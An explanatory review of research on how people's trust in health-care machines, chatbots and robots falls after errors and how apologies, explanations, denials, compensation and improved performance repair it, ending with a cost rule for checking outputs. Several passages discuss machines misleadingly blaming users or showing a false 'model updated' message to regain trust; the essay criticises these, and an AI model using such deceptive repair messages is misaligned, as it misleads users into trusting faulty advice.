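The experiment by Pak and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. In it, 146 people read 16 short stories about someone using a machine. The participants were undergraduates, cadets at the US Military Academy and older adults with an average age of about 70. Each story involved consumer electronics, transport, banking or health. The machine worked in half of the stories and failed in the other half. It only gave information in half of the stories, and made a decision or acted in the rest. After each story, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the character should trust the machine.

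In one story, a rancher called Jack relies on a weather radio to warn him of storms within 15 miles, but it sounds an alarm for a storm more than 500 miles away. In another, Jean receives a pacemaker that adjusts to her activity, and six months later she is living normally.

None of the machines was a digital assistant. The consumer electronics were a spell-checker, an auto-correct tool, a television recorder and the weather radio, which are at best stand-ins for one. The average ratings, combining working and failing machines, were:

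| Field | Students | Cadets | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer electronics | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Transport | 5.0 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| Banking | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Health | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

Students and older adults trusted health-care machines significantly less than consumer electronics, but no less than banking machines. Cadets' ratings did not differ significantly between fields.

Students recommended trusting working machines much more than failing ones (5.6 versus 3.5). Strangely, a failure made no significant difference to cadets (4.5 for working machines and 4.8 for failing ones) or older adults (5.0 and 4.9). Pak and colleagues suggest that cadets learn to treat automation as a teammate and that older adults tend to be complacent about it. However, the three groups scored about the same on a questionnaire about complacency.

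The effect of a failure differed significantly between fields, but unfortunately Pak and colleagues never reported which fields lost the most trust. They followed up only interactions that they had predicted or that had a partial eta squared above 0.14, a common threshold for a large effect. This interaction had a value of 0.11, which means roughly that it accounted for 11% of the variation in ratings that other effects didn't explain. That isn't trivial. For comparison, they cite a meta-analysis in which factors such as a robot's reliability and appearance explained about 6% of the variation in trust.

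Even a full breakdown would have been hard to interpret. Each of the 16 stories featured a different device, so the effect of failing is mixed up with people's opinions of particular devices, such as insulin pumps and blood-pressure cuffs. The paper is also inconsistent about which devices failed. Its table lists the pacemaker as less reliable and the weather radio as more reliable, but the stories about Jean and Jack show the opposite. Swapping the table's two labels would resolve both contradictions, so the labels are probably reversed.

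### Health doesn't always rank last

Other comparisons put health near the top for trust. In *Trust in Automation: Comparison of Automobile, Robot, Medical, and Cyber Aid Technologies*, McDonald, Mehta and Hopko (2021) surveyed people online about four kinds of automation. Respondents ranked medical devices as the most trusted, but on a separate index of trust, cyber aids came first and medical devices second. Vehicles and robots were the least trusted on both measures, although transport had been among the most trusted fields in the stories.

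*The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of disclaimers on advice, also found that trust was highest for health. Participants gave paragraphs about medicine and wellness an average trust rating of 4.15, compared with 3.85 for finance and 3.84 for AI-generated information.

The conflict may arise because half of the stories described a failure, while McDonald and colleagues asked about kinds of technology in general. If people expect a lot of medical devices but react badly when one fails, health could come first in a survey of attitudes and last in a set of stories about failures. That would support the idea that failures do more damage in health, but it doesn't fit the older adults well. They gave health the lowest rating of any group, yet their average trust was almost the same whether machines worked or failed.

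A simpler reason is that "health-care machine" covers very different things. Someone may trust a thermometer completely but dread using an insulin pump. The ranking then depends on which devices people think of, or which ones the researchers happened to choose.

### The same kind of error in two fields

Two other comparisons examined errors directly, but neither compared a health-care machine's error with an assistant's. Freel and colleagues used an image classifier that made mild or severe errors. They told half of their participants to imagine they were military operators and the other half to imagine they were moderating social media for children aged 13 to 17. The researchers conclude that people were less forgiving in the military setting. In that setting, trust was 0.81 to 0.85 points lower on a 5-point scale after a severe error on the last image than in the two groups that saw no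 error. In the social media setting, the difference was 0.28 to 0.55 points and wasn't statistically significant.

But a significant drop in one setting and a non-significant drop in the other don't establish that the settings differ. In a direct test, the setting didn't significantly change the combined effect of an error's severity and timing (p = 0.58). Nor did it significantly change the effect of severity alone (p = 0.35). Participants' comments do suggest a difference, as those in the military setting mentioned serious consequences more often. One said the classifier's mistake "could have ended lives". But people may well talk about an error differently even if their trust falls by the same amount.

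The other comparison involves mistakes by people who work with AI. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human adviser, who in some conditions missed an invalid choice. In a follow-up (2026), they showed 166 people a video of a technician scanning a patient's leg for a blood clot. In some versions, the technician twice lost sight of the vein or produced a poor image. Some advisers and technicians worked without AI, some could ask an AI to check their work, and some had an AI that monitored them automatically. The mistakes were always corrected before the end.

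Both studies collected the same eight ratings of the human expert, including expertise, integrity and willingness to use the same person again, and mistakes lowered all of them. The size of these drops did not differ significantly between advising and medicine. The effect of the form of AI support on the drops also did not differ significantly between the two fields. The result closest to significance was for willingness to use the expert again (p = 0.054). It became significant in some exploratory analyses, but that was because automatic monitoring made people more willing to return to a technician who had made no mistakes.

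These results also show why lower trust and a larger fall in trust after a mistake need separate tests. Without AI, the technician's expertise was rated 4.61 out of 7 on average, and the adviser's 5.87. People thought less of the technician overall, but there was no sign that mistakes lowered their opinion of the technician more than their opinion of the adviser.

This is weak evidence that the field doesn't matter. With about 80 people for each combination of field and performance, the comparison could reliably detect only a large difference between the drops, of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more. Participants in the advising study also used an interactive program, while those in the medical study watched a video. Most importantly, the AI never made a mistake in either study, so neither can show how people would judge it after one.

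### When a general assistant gives health advice

The health-care machine and the digital assistant are often the same program. OpenAI says that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions each week, according to Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg's *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026).

Americans as a whole are wary of AI health advice. In Verasight's 2025 poll of 1,000 adults, *Americans only somewhat trust AI health advice*, 14% had high trust in chatbots' recommendations for healthier living and 25% had none.

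Landrum and colleagues compared people's trust in a nurse, a specialised health AI and ChatGPT. They had 1,502 American adults read conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. Some participants read that the adviser was a registered nurse, others that it was an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, and others that it was ChatGPT. The advice didn't depend on the label, so any difference in ratings came from the label.

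| Adviser | Credibility of the advice (1–5) | Competence of the adviser (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 5.60 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 4.88 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 4.82 |

Participants trusted the adviser no more when it was labelled an AI nurse than when it was called ChatGPT. The researchers removed anyone who couldn't say who had given the advice, so the result wasn't due to participants overlooking the label. Landrum and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may benefit from being well known, while few people had any prior impression of an AI nurse. Participants each rated only one adviser, and might have favoured the AI nurse if they had compared the two.

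The label did seem to matter to some people. Those more sceptical of doctors tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18), but ratings of ChatGPT showed no such link. The researchers treat this as an exploratory result that needs repeating.

All the advice in this experiment was medically accurate, but half of the participants received advice that went against common sense, such as full-fat dairy for someone trying to lower their cholesterol or acid reflux treatment for someone with chest discomfort. Such advice can look like an error to someone without medical training. Participants found it less credible than advice that matched their expectations (3.12 versus 3.46). The size of this difference didn't depend significantly on who gave the advice, so there was no sign that people judged dubious-looking advice more harshly when it came from an AI nurse than when it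 came from ChatGPT.

Someone who learns that advice was false might react differently from someone who just finds it odd. In an interview for Dolan's *People trust human nurses more than AI* (2026), Landrum stresses that the experiment didn't test whether people can recognise wrong advice, and that participants didn't use the tools or face a real health scare.

### Severity

The most obvious reason to judge a health-care machine harshly is that its errors can do more harm, and there is some evidence that harm matters. In the image-classifier experiment, severe errors left lower trust than mild ones. In Landrum and colleagues' conversations, advice that went against common sense lost 0.20 points of credibility when the question was about diet and 0.48 points when it was about chest discomfort. Both conversations concerned health, so the field can't explain the difference. However, risk wasn't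 the only thing that differed between them, since many people have heard that chest pain is an emergency.

Severity doesn't explain how the four fields in the stories ranked for trust. Pak and colleagues counted health and transport as high in severity, because a failure could injure someone, and banking and consumer electronics as low. Students' average trust was about 4.5 in the high-severity fields and 4.6 in the low-severity ones. Older adults trusted transport more than the other three fields.

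This division may be too crude. A banking error can be serious for someone whose rent payment fails, and two of the four transport devices, a speed-limit alert and a GPS navigator, seldom hurt anyone by being wrong. The other two, a blind-spot alert and automatic brakes, are more dangerous when they fail. Older adults must have trusted those highly too, because their ratings for transport averaged 6.3 with little variation. Pak and colleagues suggest that older people welcome anything that helps them keep driving, because driving keeps them independent. If so, trust depends on what a person would lose without the machine as well as on the harm its failure might cause, though the experiment measured neither.

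Nor is a low tolerance for errors peculiar to medicine. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, a survey of 3,086 people in Germany, covered algorithms for credit scoring and for predicting whether offenders will commit another crime. People thought these algorithms made fewer errors than they do, and were willing to accept even fewer than that. (Whether the cost of medical errors justifies more caution is a separate question from whether people react more strongly to them.)

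### Familiarity

People may also trust familiar technology more. McDonald and colleagues found that familiarity was among the largest contributors to trust in a technology, along with how important and useful people thought it was. The ASCO Post's *Most People Trust AI Less Than Physicians, Survey Finds* describes two national surveys whose researchers suggest that using generative AI may make people more willing to accept AI in health care.

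Differences in familiarity match some of the differences in trust across the stories. Pak and colleagues took their familiarity figures from an earlier survey, which scored each kind of technology from 0 to 2. Younger adults scored 1.26 for consumer electronics, 0.89 for banking, 0.61 for transport and 0.35 for health, and the order was the same for older adults. Consumer electronics, the most familiar field, were among the most trusted, and health, the least familiar, had low trust. But both students and older adults trusted transport much more than banking, although they were probably less familiar with transport.

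To explain these exceptions, Pak and colleagues suggest that students distrusted health-care machines because they were unfamiliar with them, that older adults distrusted them because they knew the machines' limitations, and that both groups trusted transport machines because they didn't know those machines' limitations. Each suggestion is plausible alone, but together they could explain any result, because they treat unfamiliarity as a reason for both distrust and trust.

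Experience with AI may also be a sign of a more trusting person. In Landrum and colleagues' experiment, people who had used generative AI more gave higher ratings to ChatGPT and the AI nurse. They also rated the human nurse higher, which using a chatbot is unlikely to explain.

Even if familiarity raises trust, it may not prevent a larger drop in trust after an error, because in the updating model only experience with the machine's past performance does that. Someone who knows pacemakers only from advertisements might start with high trust and lose much of it after the first fault.

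### How easy the task looks

Pak and colleagues also consider whether the health and banking machines failed at tasks that looked easy, such as monitoring a vital sign or transferring money. Detecting a distant storm or braking in a split second looks harder. People react more strongly to errors on easy tasks, so this would explain why they had low trust in the health and banking machines but not in the transport ones. It is the only explanation here that groups the four fields correctly.

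This explanation is uncertain because participants were not asked how hard the tasks looked. Checking spelling and recording a television programme also seem like easy jobs for a machine, yet trust in consumer electronics was relatively high. If people were reacting to easy errors, trust in health and banking should have been low mainly in the stories where the machine failed. A breakdown of the interaction would have tested this, but it was not reported.

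*How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, which describes an experiment within one field, gives better evidence that the apparent ease of a task can affect how far trust falls after a mistake. About 650 people rated their trust in a system after it made a mistake on one of two financial tasks. Trust averaged only a few points higher on the harder task (66.6) than on the easier one (63.2), and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for trust before the mistake. Calling the system an "AI" instead of an "algorithm" had a slightly larger effect, raising trust after the mistake from 62.7 to 67.1.

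### Informing and acting

A blood-glucose meter gives its owner a number, while an insulin pump delivers a drug. The cadets rated these two kinds of health-care machine very differently. In the health stories, machines that only informed averaged 6.2, the cadets' highest rating for any field, and machines that acted averaged 2.7, their lowest. The overall health rating of 4.4 combines the two, so it doesn't show this gap.

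In the other fields, cadets also preferred machines that only informed, but the gap was largest in health. Pak and colleagues attribute this to military training, in which automated systems can have grave consequences. Students and older adults showed no such preference in health, and older adults trusted banking machines more when those machines acted.

Even the cadets' result has another explanation, since they may have disliked the possible harm more than the loss of control. In the health stories, the machines that gave information were a blood-pressure cuff and a glucose meter, while the ones that acted were a pacemaker and an insulin pump, which can kill someone if they malfunction.

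In many comparisons between health-care machines and digital assistants, the machines differ in what they can do as well as in their field. If people judge a faulty pacemaker more harshly than a chatbot that gets a date wrong, the reason could be that the pacemaker acts on the body while the chatbot only supplies text. It would be fairer to compare a pacemaker with an assistant that can spend its owner's money, since both act, or a symptom checker with a chatbot, since both only supply information.

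### Who can check the answer

People can check some machines themselves but need an expert to check others. *Identifying Factors that Influence Trust* (Carlson, Desai and colleagues, 2013) surveyed people in the United States and Canada about what would influence their trust in a driverless car or in a computer system that diagnoses illness, such as IBM's Watson. The survey received 737 usable responses, each with ratings of about 30 factors.

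Verification of the diagnosis and the doctor's ability to use the machine were in the most influential third of the factors for the diagnostic system. Respondents' own understanding of how the system worked was in the bottom third for the diagnostic system but in the top third for the car. People apparently expected to judge a car for themselves and to leave the diagnostic system to a doctor.

Seeing the system fail ranked in the middle third of factors for both machines, so respondents didn't treat failure as especially important in medicine. But people may not predict their own reactions well, and a factor's rank doesn't show how far trust would fall after a failure.

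If people can't easily check a machine's work, they might be wary of it from the start, since they can't correct it themselves. They might also keep trusting a faulty machine because they don't notice its errors. Neither possibility explains the ranking in the stories, where people put little trust in banking machines even though anyone can compare a balance with a statement.

Carlson and colleagues' respondents were counting on a doctor being involved, but often no doctor is involved when a general assistant gives health advice. People who can't check the advice may judge it by whether it sounds right, as Landrum and colleagues' participants seem to have done. They could then lose trust in an assistant that gives correct but surprising advice, and keep trusting one that gives false advice they expected.

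## What repairs trust, and does it take longer for a health-care machine?

After a false output, trust can be repaired by a message about the error from the machine or its maker, or by the machine performing well afterwards. Researchers have mostly studied messages, probably because adding an apology to an experiment is easier than following people for months while they use a machine. They know a fair amount about which messages help, but much less about how long recovery takes.

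### How each strategy could restore trust

Suppose a home blood-pressure monitor shows a reading that is far too high. Its owner hurries to a clinic, where a nurse finds that her blood pressure is normal. Several things might restore her trust in the monitor:

| Strategy | Example | How it could restore trust |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | The screen shows a message saying sorry for the wrong reading | She forgives the error |
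| Explanation | A message says that the cuff was too loose | She understands the cause and can judge whether it will happen again |
| Denial | A message blames her for moving her arm, though she kept still | She stops blaming the monitor |
| Promise | A message says that future readings will be accurate | She thinks about the next reading instead of the last one |
| Compensation | The manufacturer pays for her trip to the clinic | The error costs her less |
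| Better performance | The next 20 readings match the clinic's | She has new evidence that the monitor works |

Esterwood (2023), in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, links apologies to forgiving, explanations to informing, promises to forgetting and denials to misinforming. These links are still hypotheses. A denial misinforms because it usually gives a false cause. If the owner really had moved her arm, the message blaming her would be a correct explanation.

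*A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (Pak and Rovira, 2023) treats every repair message as an attempt at persuasion. An explanation gives the owner something to evaluate. If she has the time and interest to think it through, and it convinces her, the repair should last. A bare apology gives her nothing to evaluate, so any trust it restores should fade, and repeating it should help less each time. Pak and Rovira draw these predictions from persuasion research and use them to reinterpret earlier studies of machines, but they ran no experiment of their own.

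In their model, the effect of a message depends partly on who receives it. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid a pothole and then only apologises, a passenger who saw the pothole can work out why it swerved. By the same reasoning, a detailed explanation may do little to repair trust if a patient is too ill or frightened to follow it.

### Measuring how much trust returns

One way to measure repair is to ask what share of the lost trust came back. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions*, the study in which a robot failed a delivery task, provides the numbers for this. Thirty students at Virginia Tech worked with a four-legged robot that had an arm and a small screen. In one task it fetched foam bricks, and in the other it counted the bricks left in a storage area. Each time, the robot succeeded, then failed, then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Students rated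 their trust from 0 to 100 after each event:

| Task | After success | After failure | After apology | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

For the fetching task, trust fell by 19.5 points after the violation and rose by 8.6 after the apology, which is 44% of the fall. But the amount of repair depends on which earlier rating is used as the baseline. Students had rated their trust at 65.3 before they worked with the robot, and compared with that rating, the apology after the fetching task repaired trust completely.

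The percentages also don't show what effect the apology had, because every student received one. Some of the rise could have come from irritation wearing off.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* reports that students' ratings of the robot's warmth mostly recovered after the fetching task, returning to the high 70s. Their ratings of its competence had fallen to the low 50s and recovered only to the low 60s. This seems reasonable, because the robot's apology didn't show that it could now deliver a brick.

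Many studies can't produce a percentage like this. Pak and Rovira point out that most of them measure trust only after the repair attempt, and that the time between the error, the message and the questionnaire varies from study to study.

The gap matters, as Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, found with a firefighting game that lasted about 20 minutes. Halfway through, a robot teammate refused to come and help. It told 19 players only that it was busy, and told another 19 that it had to help someone out of the building first. After 30 seconds it came back, and the game continued in the same way for everyone. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at several points:

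| What the robot said | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was busy | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| It had to help someone else first | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation seemed to make little difference just after the refusal. But by the end of the game, players who had heard it had regained 98% of their lost trust, compared with 51% for those who hadn't.

The evidence for this near-complete repair comes from a single question, however. Players also completed a 20-item trust questionnaire before and after the game, and their scores fell by 6.4 points without the explanation and by 5.8 points with it. Webb and colleagues stress that only the drop without the explanation was statistically significant, but the two drops were almost the same size. The robot had also made no error. It had refused for a good reason, whereas there is often no good reason for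 a machine's false output.

### What a repair message adds

Esterwood and Robert's 2025 meta-analysis of 22 robot studies with 3,763 participants measured what repair messages add by comparing them with silence (summarised in Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). The messages had a statistically significant effect, but Esterwood describes it as "so small that it's not practically meaningful". Apologies and explanations worked best.

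People may still regain trust in a robot after it makes a mistake. The meta-analysis measured how much more people trusted a robot when it tried to repair trust than when it didn't. If trust recovers by itself as the robot goes on working, a message can add very little even though most of the trust comes back.

The good result for explanations is surprising, because in their 2022 review Esterwood and Robert had found one study in which explanations repaired trust and five in which they didn't. (For apologies, three studies found repair, two found none and one found that the apology made things worse.) The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because small studies can easily miss a small benefit that shows up when their data are combined.

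Trust is harder to repair after repeated mistakes. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023) describes an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes. The robot responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises, but none fully restored its trustworthiness after the third mistake. According to Esterwood's later summary, denials did worst and the other three did about equally well.

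Robert's claim that the result supports the adage "three strikes and you're out" goes too far, because the researchers measured trustworthiness only once, at the end. Trust might have recovered fully after the first mistake, or might have recovered later if the robot had gone on to work well. It's also unclear that people should have trusted the robot fully, since the task was to process ten boxes in a virtual warehouse and the robot picked the wrong box three times. Esterwood reports that in a related experiment, which measured trust after each of three mistakes, repair messages made a significant difference only after the second mistake.

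A promise to improve carries an extra risk, because the machine may break it. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* cites a study by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot made such a promise and then failed again. Trust fell further than when the robot had said nothing about its first failure. No developer can honestly promise that a language model will never invent another citation, so a more modest statement would be safer.

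Admitting the problem seems to help even when the machine can't identify it. In the *Oops* experiment, 54 people solved puzzles with a robot arm that failed three times. They rated the robot higher when it said that something might have gone wrong than when it carried on as if nothing had happened. Their opinion of it also fell less when the same failure recurred than when the failures varied, perhaps because people can prepare for a fault they know about.

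The evidence on denials conflicts. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) found that denying a mistake, justifying it and promising to do better all worked for a robot in a game. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), a denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did. Esterwood and Robert suggest that a denial works only if the person is unsure what caused the failure. Someone who watches a robot drop a package has little doubt, but the owner of the blood-pressure monitor might believe she caused the error by moving her arm, so a denial could succeed and leave her trusting a faulty monitor.

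Compensation has had less attention, but it worked best in *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), an online experiment that compared it with an apology, a denial, an explanation and silence. It increased people's trust and their willingness to work with the robot again, and reduced their discomfort. It is easier to compensate someone for a wrong grocery order than for a missed cancer, which no payment can fully make up for.

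### Errors are easier to repair than choices

An explanation can also make matters worse if it reveals that the machine knowingly put the user at risk. Kox and colleagues tested this with 44 students who carried out two simulated military missions. A virtual partner, either a soldier or a robot, led the way and warned of explosives. In each mission, a bomb went off a few metres ahead. The partner later said either that its sensor had been too weak to detect the bomb (an error) or that it had taken the quickest route because time was short (a choice). Students rated the partner from 1 to 5:

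| Explanation | Rating | Before the bomb | After the bomb | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the partner blamed its sensor, students became almost as confident in its honesty and good will as they had been at the start. When it said it had chosen the risky route, their view of its good will fell even further than it had after the bomb. Whether the partner was a human or a robot made no significant difference.

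Kox and colleagues conclude that the error explanation repaired all three ratings, meaning that all three rose. But the ability rating regained only 0.6 of the 1.6 points it had lost. Students had no reason to restore the rest, since the partner had just reported that its sensor was weak and had not replaced it. The brick-fetching robot's apology similarly restored warmth more than competence. This seriously limits what messages can do after a false output, which people usually read as a failure of ability.

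The difference between errors and choices could matter in medicine, where some errors follow from deliberate decisions. For example, the developers of a screening program may accept some missed cases to avoid false alarms. A hospital could truthfully explain a missed case this way, but the patient might find that choice harder to forgive than a malfunction. This remains a guess, because the bomb experiment did not involve patients.

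### When the machine gets better

Good performance is the most direct evidence that a machine deserves trust again. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) tested how far it restores trust, with and without a message. They had 300 people judge an AI's labels for pictures, half of them seeing shapes and half seeing animals. Some pictures were familiar, such as a circle or a cat, so people could tell whether the AI was right. Others were rare animals or shapes the researchers had invented. The AI was 80% accurate for the first ten pictures, 20% for the next ten and 80% for the last ten.

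When the AI got worse, average trust on a 7-point scale fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. Before it improved, some participants saw an apology, a denial, a promise or a message that its developers had updated the model, while others saw no message. Without a message, better performance restored only part of the lost trust. One participant said that the AI "has to re-earn my trust".

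Trust should recover only partly if people remember the bad phase. A person who could check every answer and counted them all equally would have seen the AI get 8 of the first 10 right, 10 of the first 20, and 18 of all 30, so its overall score would have fallen from 80% to 50% and then risen only to 60%. Participants could check only about half of the answers, which gave them less evidence that the AI had improved.

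The update message worked best. For both shapes and animals, it left final trust about 0.7 points higher than no message did, and higher than it was before the AI got worse. An apology added about 0.3 points, but it was significantly better only than a denial. A promise made almost no difference, and a denial left trust slightly lower than no message did.

The update message may have worked because it led people to discount the ten bad answers, which would be reasonable after a real update. But the AI performed equally well in every group, so the extra trust came entirely from the message. A company could show the same message without changing anything, and users couldn't tell until the errors returned.

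The study also shows that trust can spread from answers people can check to answers they can't. The odds that participants accepted the AI's label for an unfamiliar picture were about 1.6 times as high when it had just labelled a familiar one correctly. Similarly, a patient might start to trust a program's diagnosis again because it got her age and medication right, although those are much easier to get right than a diagnosis.

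### An AI doctor that was wrong about fish oil

*Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (Chen, Luo and Yin, 2025) reports the experiment most directly relevant to repairing trust in a health-care machine. The participants were 512 people in China, nearly all of whom had used AI doctors before. They rated their trust, then imagined asking an AI doctor how much fish oil to take. Its advice contradicted what they already knew, and they rated their trust again. They then read the rest of the conversation, in which the AI doctor responded to its mistake, and gave a third rating.

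The AI doctor's response varied in three ways, which made eight versions. It attributed the error either to the system, for retrieving inaccurate information, or to the user, for providing too little. It included either practical information, such as a safe dose, or an expression of sympathy. The AI doctor appeared either as a human-like doctor or as an ordinary ChatGPT window.

On a 7-point scale, average trust fell from 5.35 to 3.19 after the bad advice and rose to 3.88 after the response. People therefore regained about 32% of the trust they had lost. The final ratings for the eight versions were:

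| Response | Ordinary chat window | Human-like doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Blamed itself and gave information | 4.11 | 3.89 |
| Blamed itself and gave sympathy | 3.82 | 4.13 |
| Blamed the user and gave information | 3.36 | 3.73 |
| Blamed the user and gave sympathy | 3.61 | 4.38 |

On average, sympathy helped slightly more than information, although Chen and colleagues had expected the reverse. Taking the blame also helped on average, but almost all of that benefit came from the versions with an ordinary chat window. With a human-like doctor, blaming the user did no harm overall. Trust was highest when a sympathetic, human-like doctor blamed the user, but even then people regained only a little over half of the trust they had lost. Each version had only about 64 people, so the exact ranking could be partly due to chance.

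Blaming the patient can repair trust, which is uncomfortable. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI doctors needn't always take full responsibility and could sometimes encourage users to give more information. That's good advice if missing information caused the error, but otherwise the denial would win back trust the AI doctor hadn't earned.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that trust in AI doctors is particularly difficult to restore, but their experiment can't show this because it included no digital assistant or other machine for comparison. Their 32% isn't comparable with the 44% and 38% for the construction robot, because those figures come from different people, errors, messages and rating scales. The experiment also had no group that saw the error without a response. All three ratings were taken in one sitting, so we don't know how much trust participants would have regained after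 a week of good advice.

### Why repair might take longer in health care

No published experiment appears to have measured how long trust takes to recover in both a health-care machine and a digital assistant. Recovery also varies among health-care machines, so one can't represent them all. In *Do Mistakes Matter?*, the same younger adults regained their trust in a robot that washed them but not in one that fed them. The claim that trust in health-care machines takes longer to repair is therefore an inference, though some good reasons support it.

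The simplest reason trust might take longer to recover in a health-care machine is that people use many of these machines less often. In the updating model's example, a user whose trust was 0.80 needed 16 successes to recover from a failure that counted four times as much as a success. An assistant used ten times a day would reach 16 successes in under two days, while a diagnostic program used once a month would take 16 months, even if users judged both machines by the same rule.

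Those times assume that the machine makes no more mistakes. If it is right 95% of the time, and each new error also counts four times as much as a success, recovery takes about 107 uses on average:

| How often the person uses the machine | Recovery with no more errors | Recovery with one error in 20 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times a day | 1.6 days | 11 days |
| Once a day | 16 days | 3.5 months |
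| Once a month | 16 months | 9 years |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that how often people use a machine could affect recovery time far more than any apology. They also show that trust in health-care machines needn't recover slowly. A diabetic who checks a glucose monitor ten times a day would regain trust as fast as the assistant's user, and a radiographer who reads 40 scans a day with an AI could see 16 correct results in a morning. If someone consulted an assistant only about their annual tax return, recovery would take 16 years.

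A success helps repair trust only if the user learns of it. Users often find out immediately whether an assistant got an everyday task right, but a patient whose scan is clear may have to wait six months for another scan to show whether the result was right. If she has one scan a month and each result takes six months to confirm, her trust would recover after 22 months instead of 16. If she finds out about only one result in four, she would need 64 months of scans.

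Errors in health care are also often more serious, and a serious error may count for more. If a missed heart problem counted eight times as much as a success, instead of four times, the user would need 32 successes instead of 16. Messages may also help less after a serious error. Esterwood and Robert cite one study in which explanations became less effective as violations became more severe. The *Oops* paper says trust tends to recover only partly after high-stakes failures, but neither source compares medicine with other fields.

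The belief that machines can't learn from their mistakes may also hinder trust repair, as it did among patients in two studies that Mertz and colleagues review. It would make repair slower for medical AI than for assistants only if people held it more strongly about medical AI, and there is no evidence that they do.

Finally, some people stop using a machine after one failure, so its later successes can't repair their trust. Esterwood told the University of Michigan School of Information that robots may never get the chance to show that they have improved. The same could happen with any machine, but someone who stops asking an assistant to send messages can still see it set timers and play music correctly. A symptom checker that does only one job has no other tasks that could rebuild trust in this way.

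Trust repair also looks more complete than it is when a survey leaves out people who stopped using the machine. Suppose an error lowers the trust of 100 patients from 0.80 to 0.57. Thirty stop using the machine and their trust stays at 0.57, while the other 70 continue until their trust returns to 0.80. A survey of current users would show complete repair, but the average across all 100 patients would be only 0.73. Patients whose hospital chose the machine can't stop using it, so they may see enough correct results to trust it again.

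## When should someone rely on a machine that has been wrong?

The decision to rely on a machine should depend on how often it is wrong, how much harm an error would do, how easily someone could catch the error, and what the person would do without the machine. A person can lose trust in a machine without having a good reason to stop using it. For example, a patient who has felt uneasy about her heart monitor since a false alarm may still do best to act on its next warning. Trust is not a sufficient reason to rely on a machine either, so even a nurse who trusts an infusion pump completely should check a dose that could kill someone.

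### When to accept an output unchecked

Suppose someone can either accept a machine's output or check it first. Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong output, *c* the cost of a check, and *d* the share of errors that a check catches.

If she accepts every output, she loses *p* × *L* on average. If she checks, she pays *c* each time and still acts on the errors that the check misses, so she loses *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Accepting is better when

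p × L < c + p × (1 − d) × L

which simplifies to

p × d × L < c

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents, so a check is worthwhile only if this loss exceeds the cost of checking. Rearranging gives *c*/(*d* × *L*) as the highest error rate at which she should accept outputs unchecked.

Suppose a check costs $1 and catches 80% of errors. If acting on a wrong output costs $10, a user should accept outputs unchecked as long as fewer than 1 in 8 are wrong. If the same mistake costs $10,000, that threshold drops to 1 in 8,000.

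A machine that is wrong once in 100 outputs is well within the first limit, but its error rate is 80 times the second limit. She could therefore accept an assistant's answer about when a shop closes but check every dose that a medical program recommends, even if the two are equally reliable. She would be applying the same rule to both, though an observer might think she was biased against medical machines.

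The rule assumes that checking never makes things worse, but people sometimes reject correct outputs. Suppose that 5% of a machine's outputs are wrong, and a person who checks them catches 80% of the errors but also rejects 10% of the correct outputs. In 100 outputs, she would prevent 4 errors and introduce 9.5. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, she should accept the outputs unchecked, even if checking takes no time or money. Someone who is much less competent in a subject than the machine could easily be in this position.

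### What one error should change

An error is often only weak evidence about *p*. In the updating model, a user with S = 95 and F = 5 expects 5% of outputs to be wrong. One more error, counted as 1, raises that to 5.9%. If her limit is 12.5%, she should keep accepting outputs. If it is 1 in 8,000, she should already have been checking them. The error changes what she should do only if her limit is between 5% and 5.9%.

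An error matters more if its cause is known. Suppose a heart monitor gave a false reading because its software can't handle an irregular heartbeat. The chance of an error is then high for patients with that condition and hardly changes for anyone else. An error may also show that mistakes do more harm than people had thought, or that the staff meant to catch them had stopped looking. In those cases *L* or *d* needs revising, even if *p* was right.

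### Comparing the machine with the alternative

The rule shows when to check a machine's outputs, but not whether to use the machine at all. That depends on the alternative. Suppose a diagnostic program is wrong in 1% of cases, an error costs 10,000 and a check costs 1. A doctor working without the program is wrong in only 0.5% of cases, but her time costs 5 per case. The expected losses are:

| Arrangement | Expected loss per case |
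|---|---|
| Program, unchecked | 100 |
| Program, with a check that catches 80% of errors | 21 |
| Program, with a check that catches 20% of errors | 81 |
| Doctor alone | 55 |

The program makes twice as many errors as the doctor, so it is the better choice only with a good check, though a poor check is better than none.

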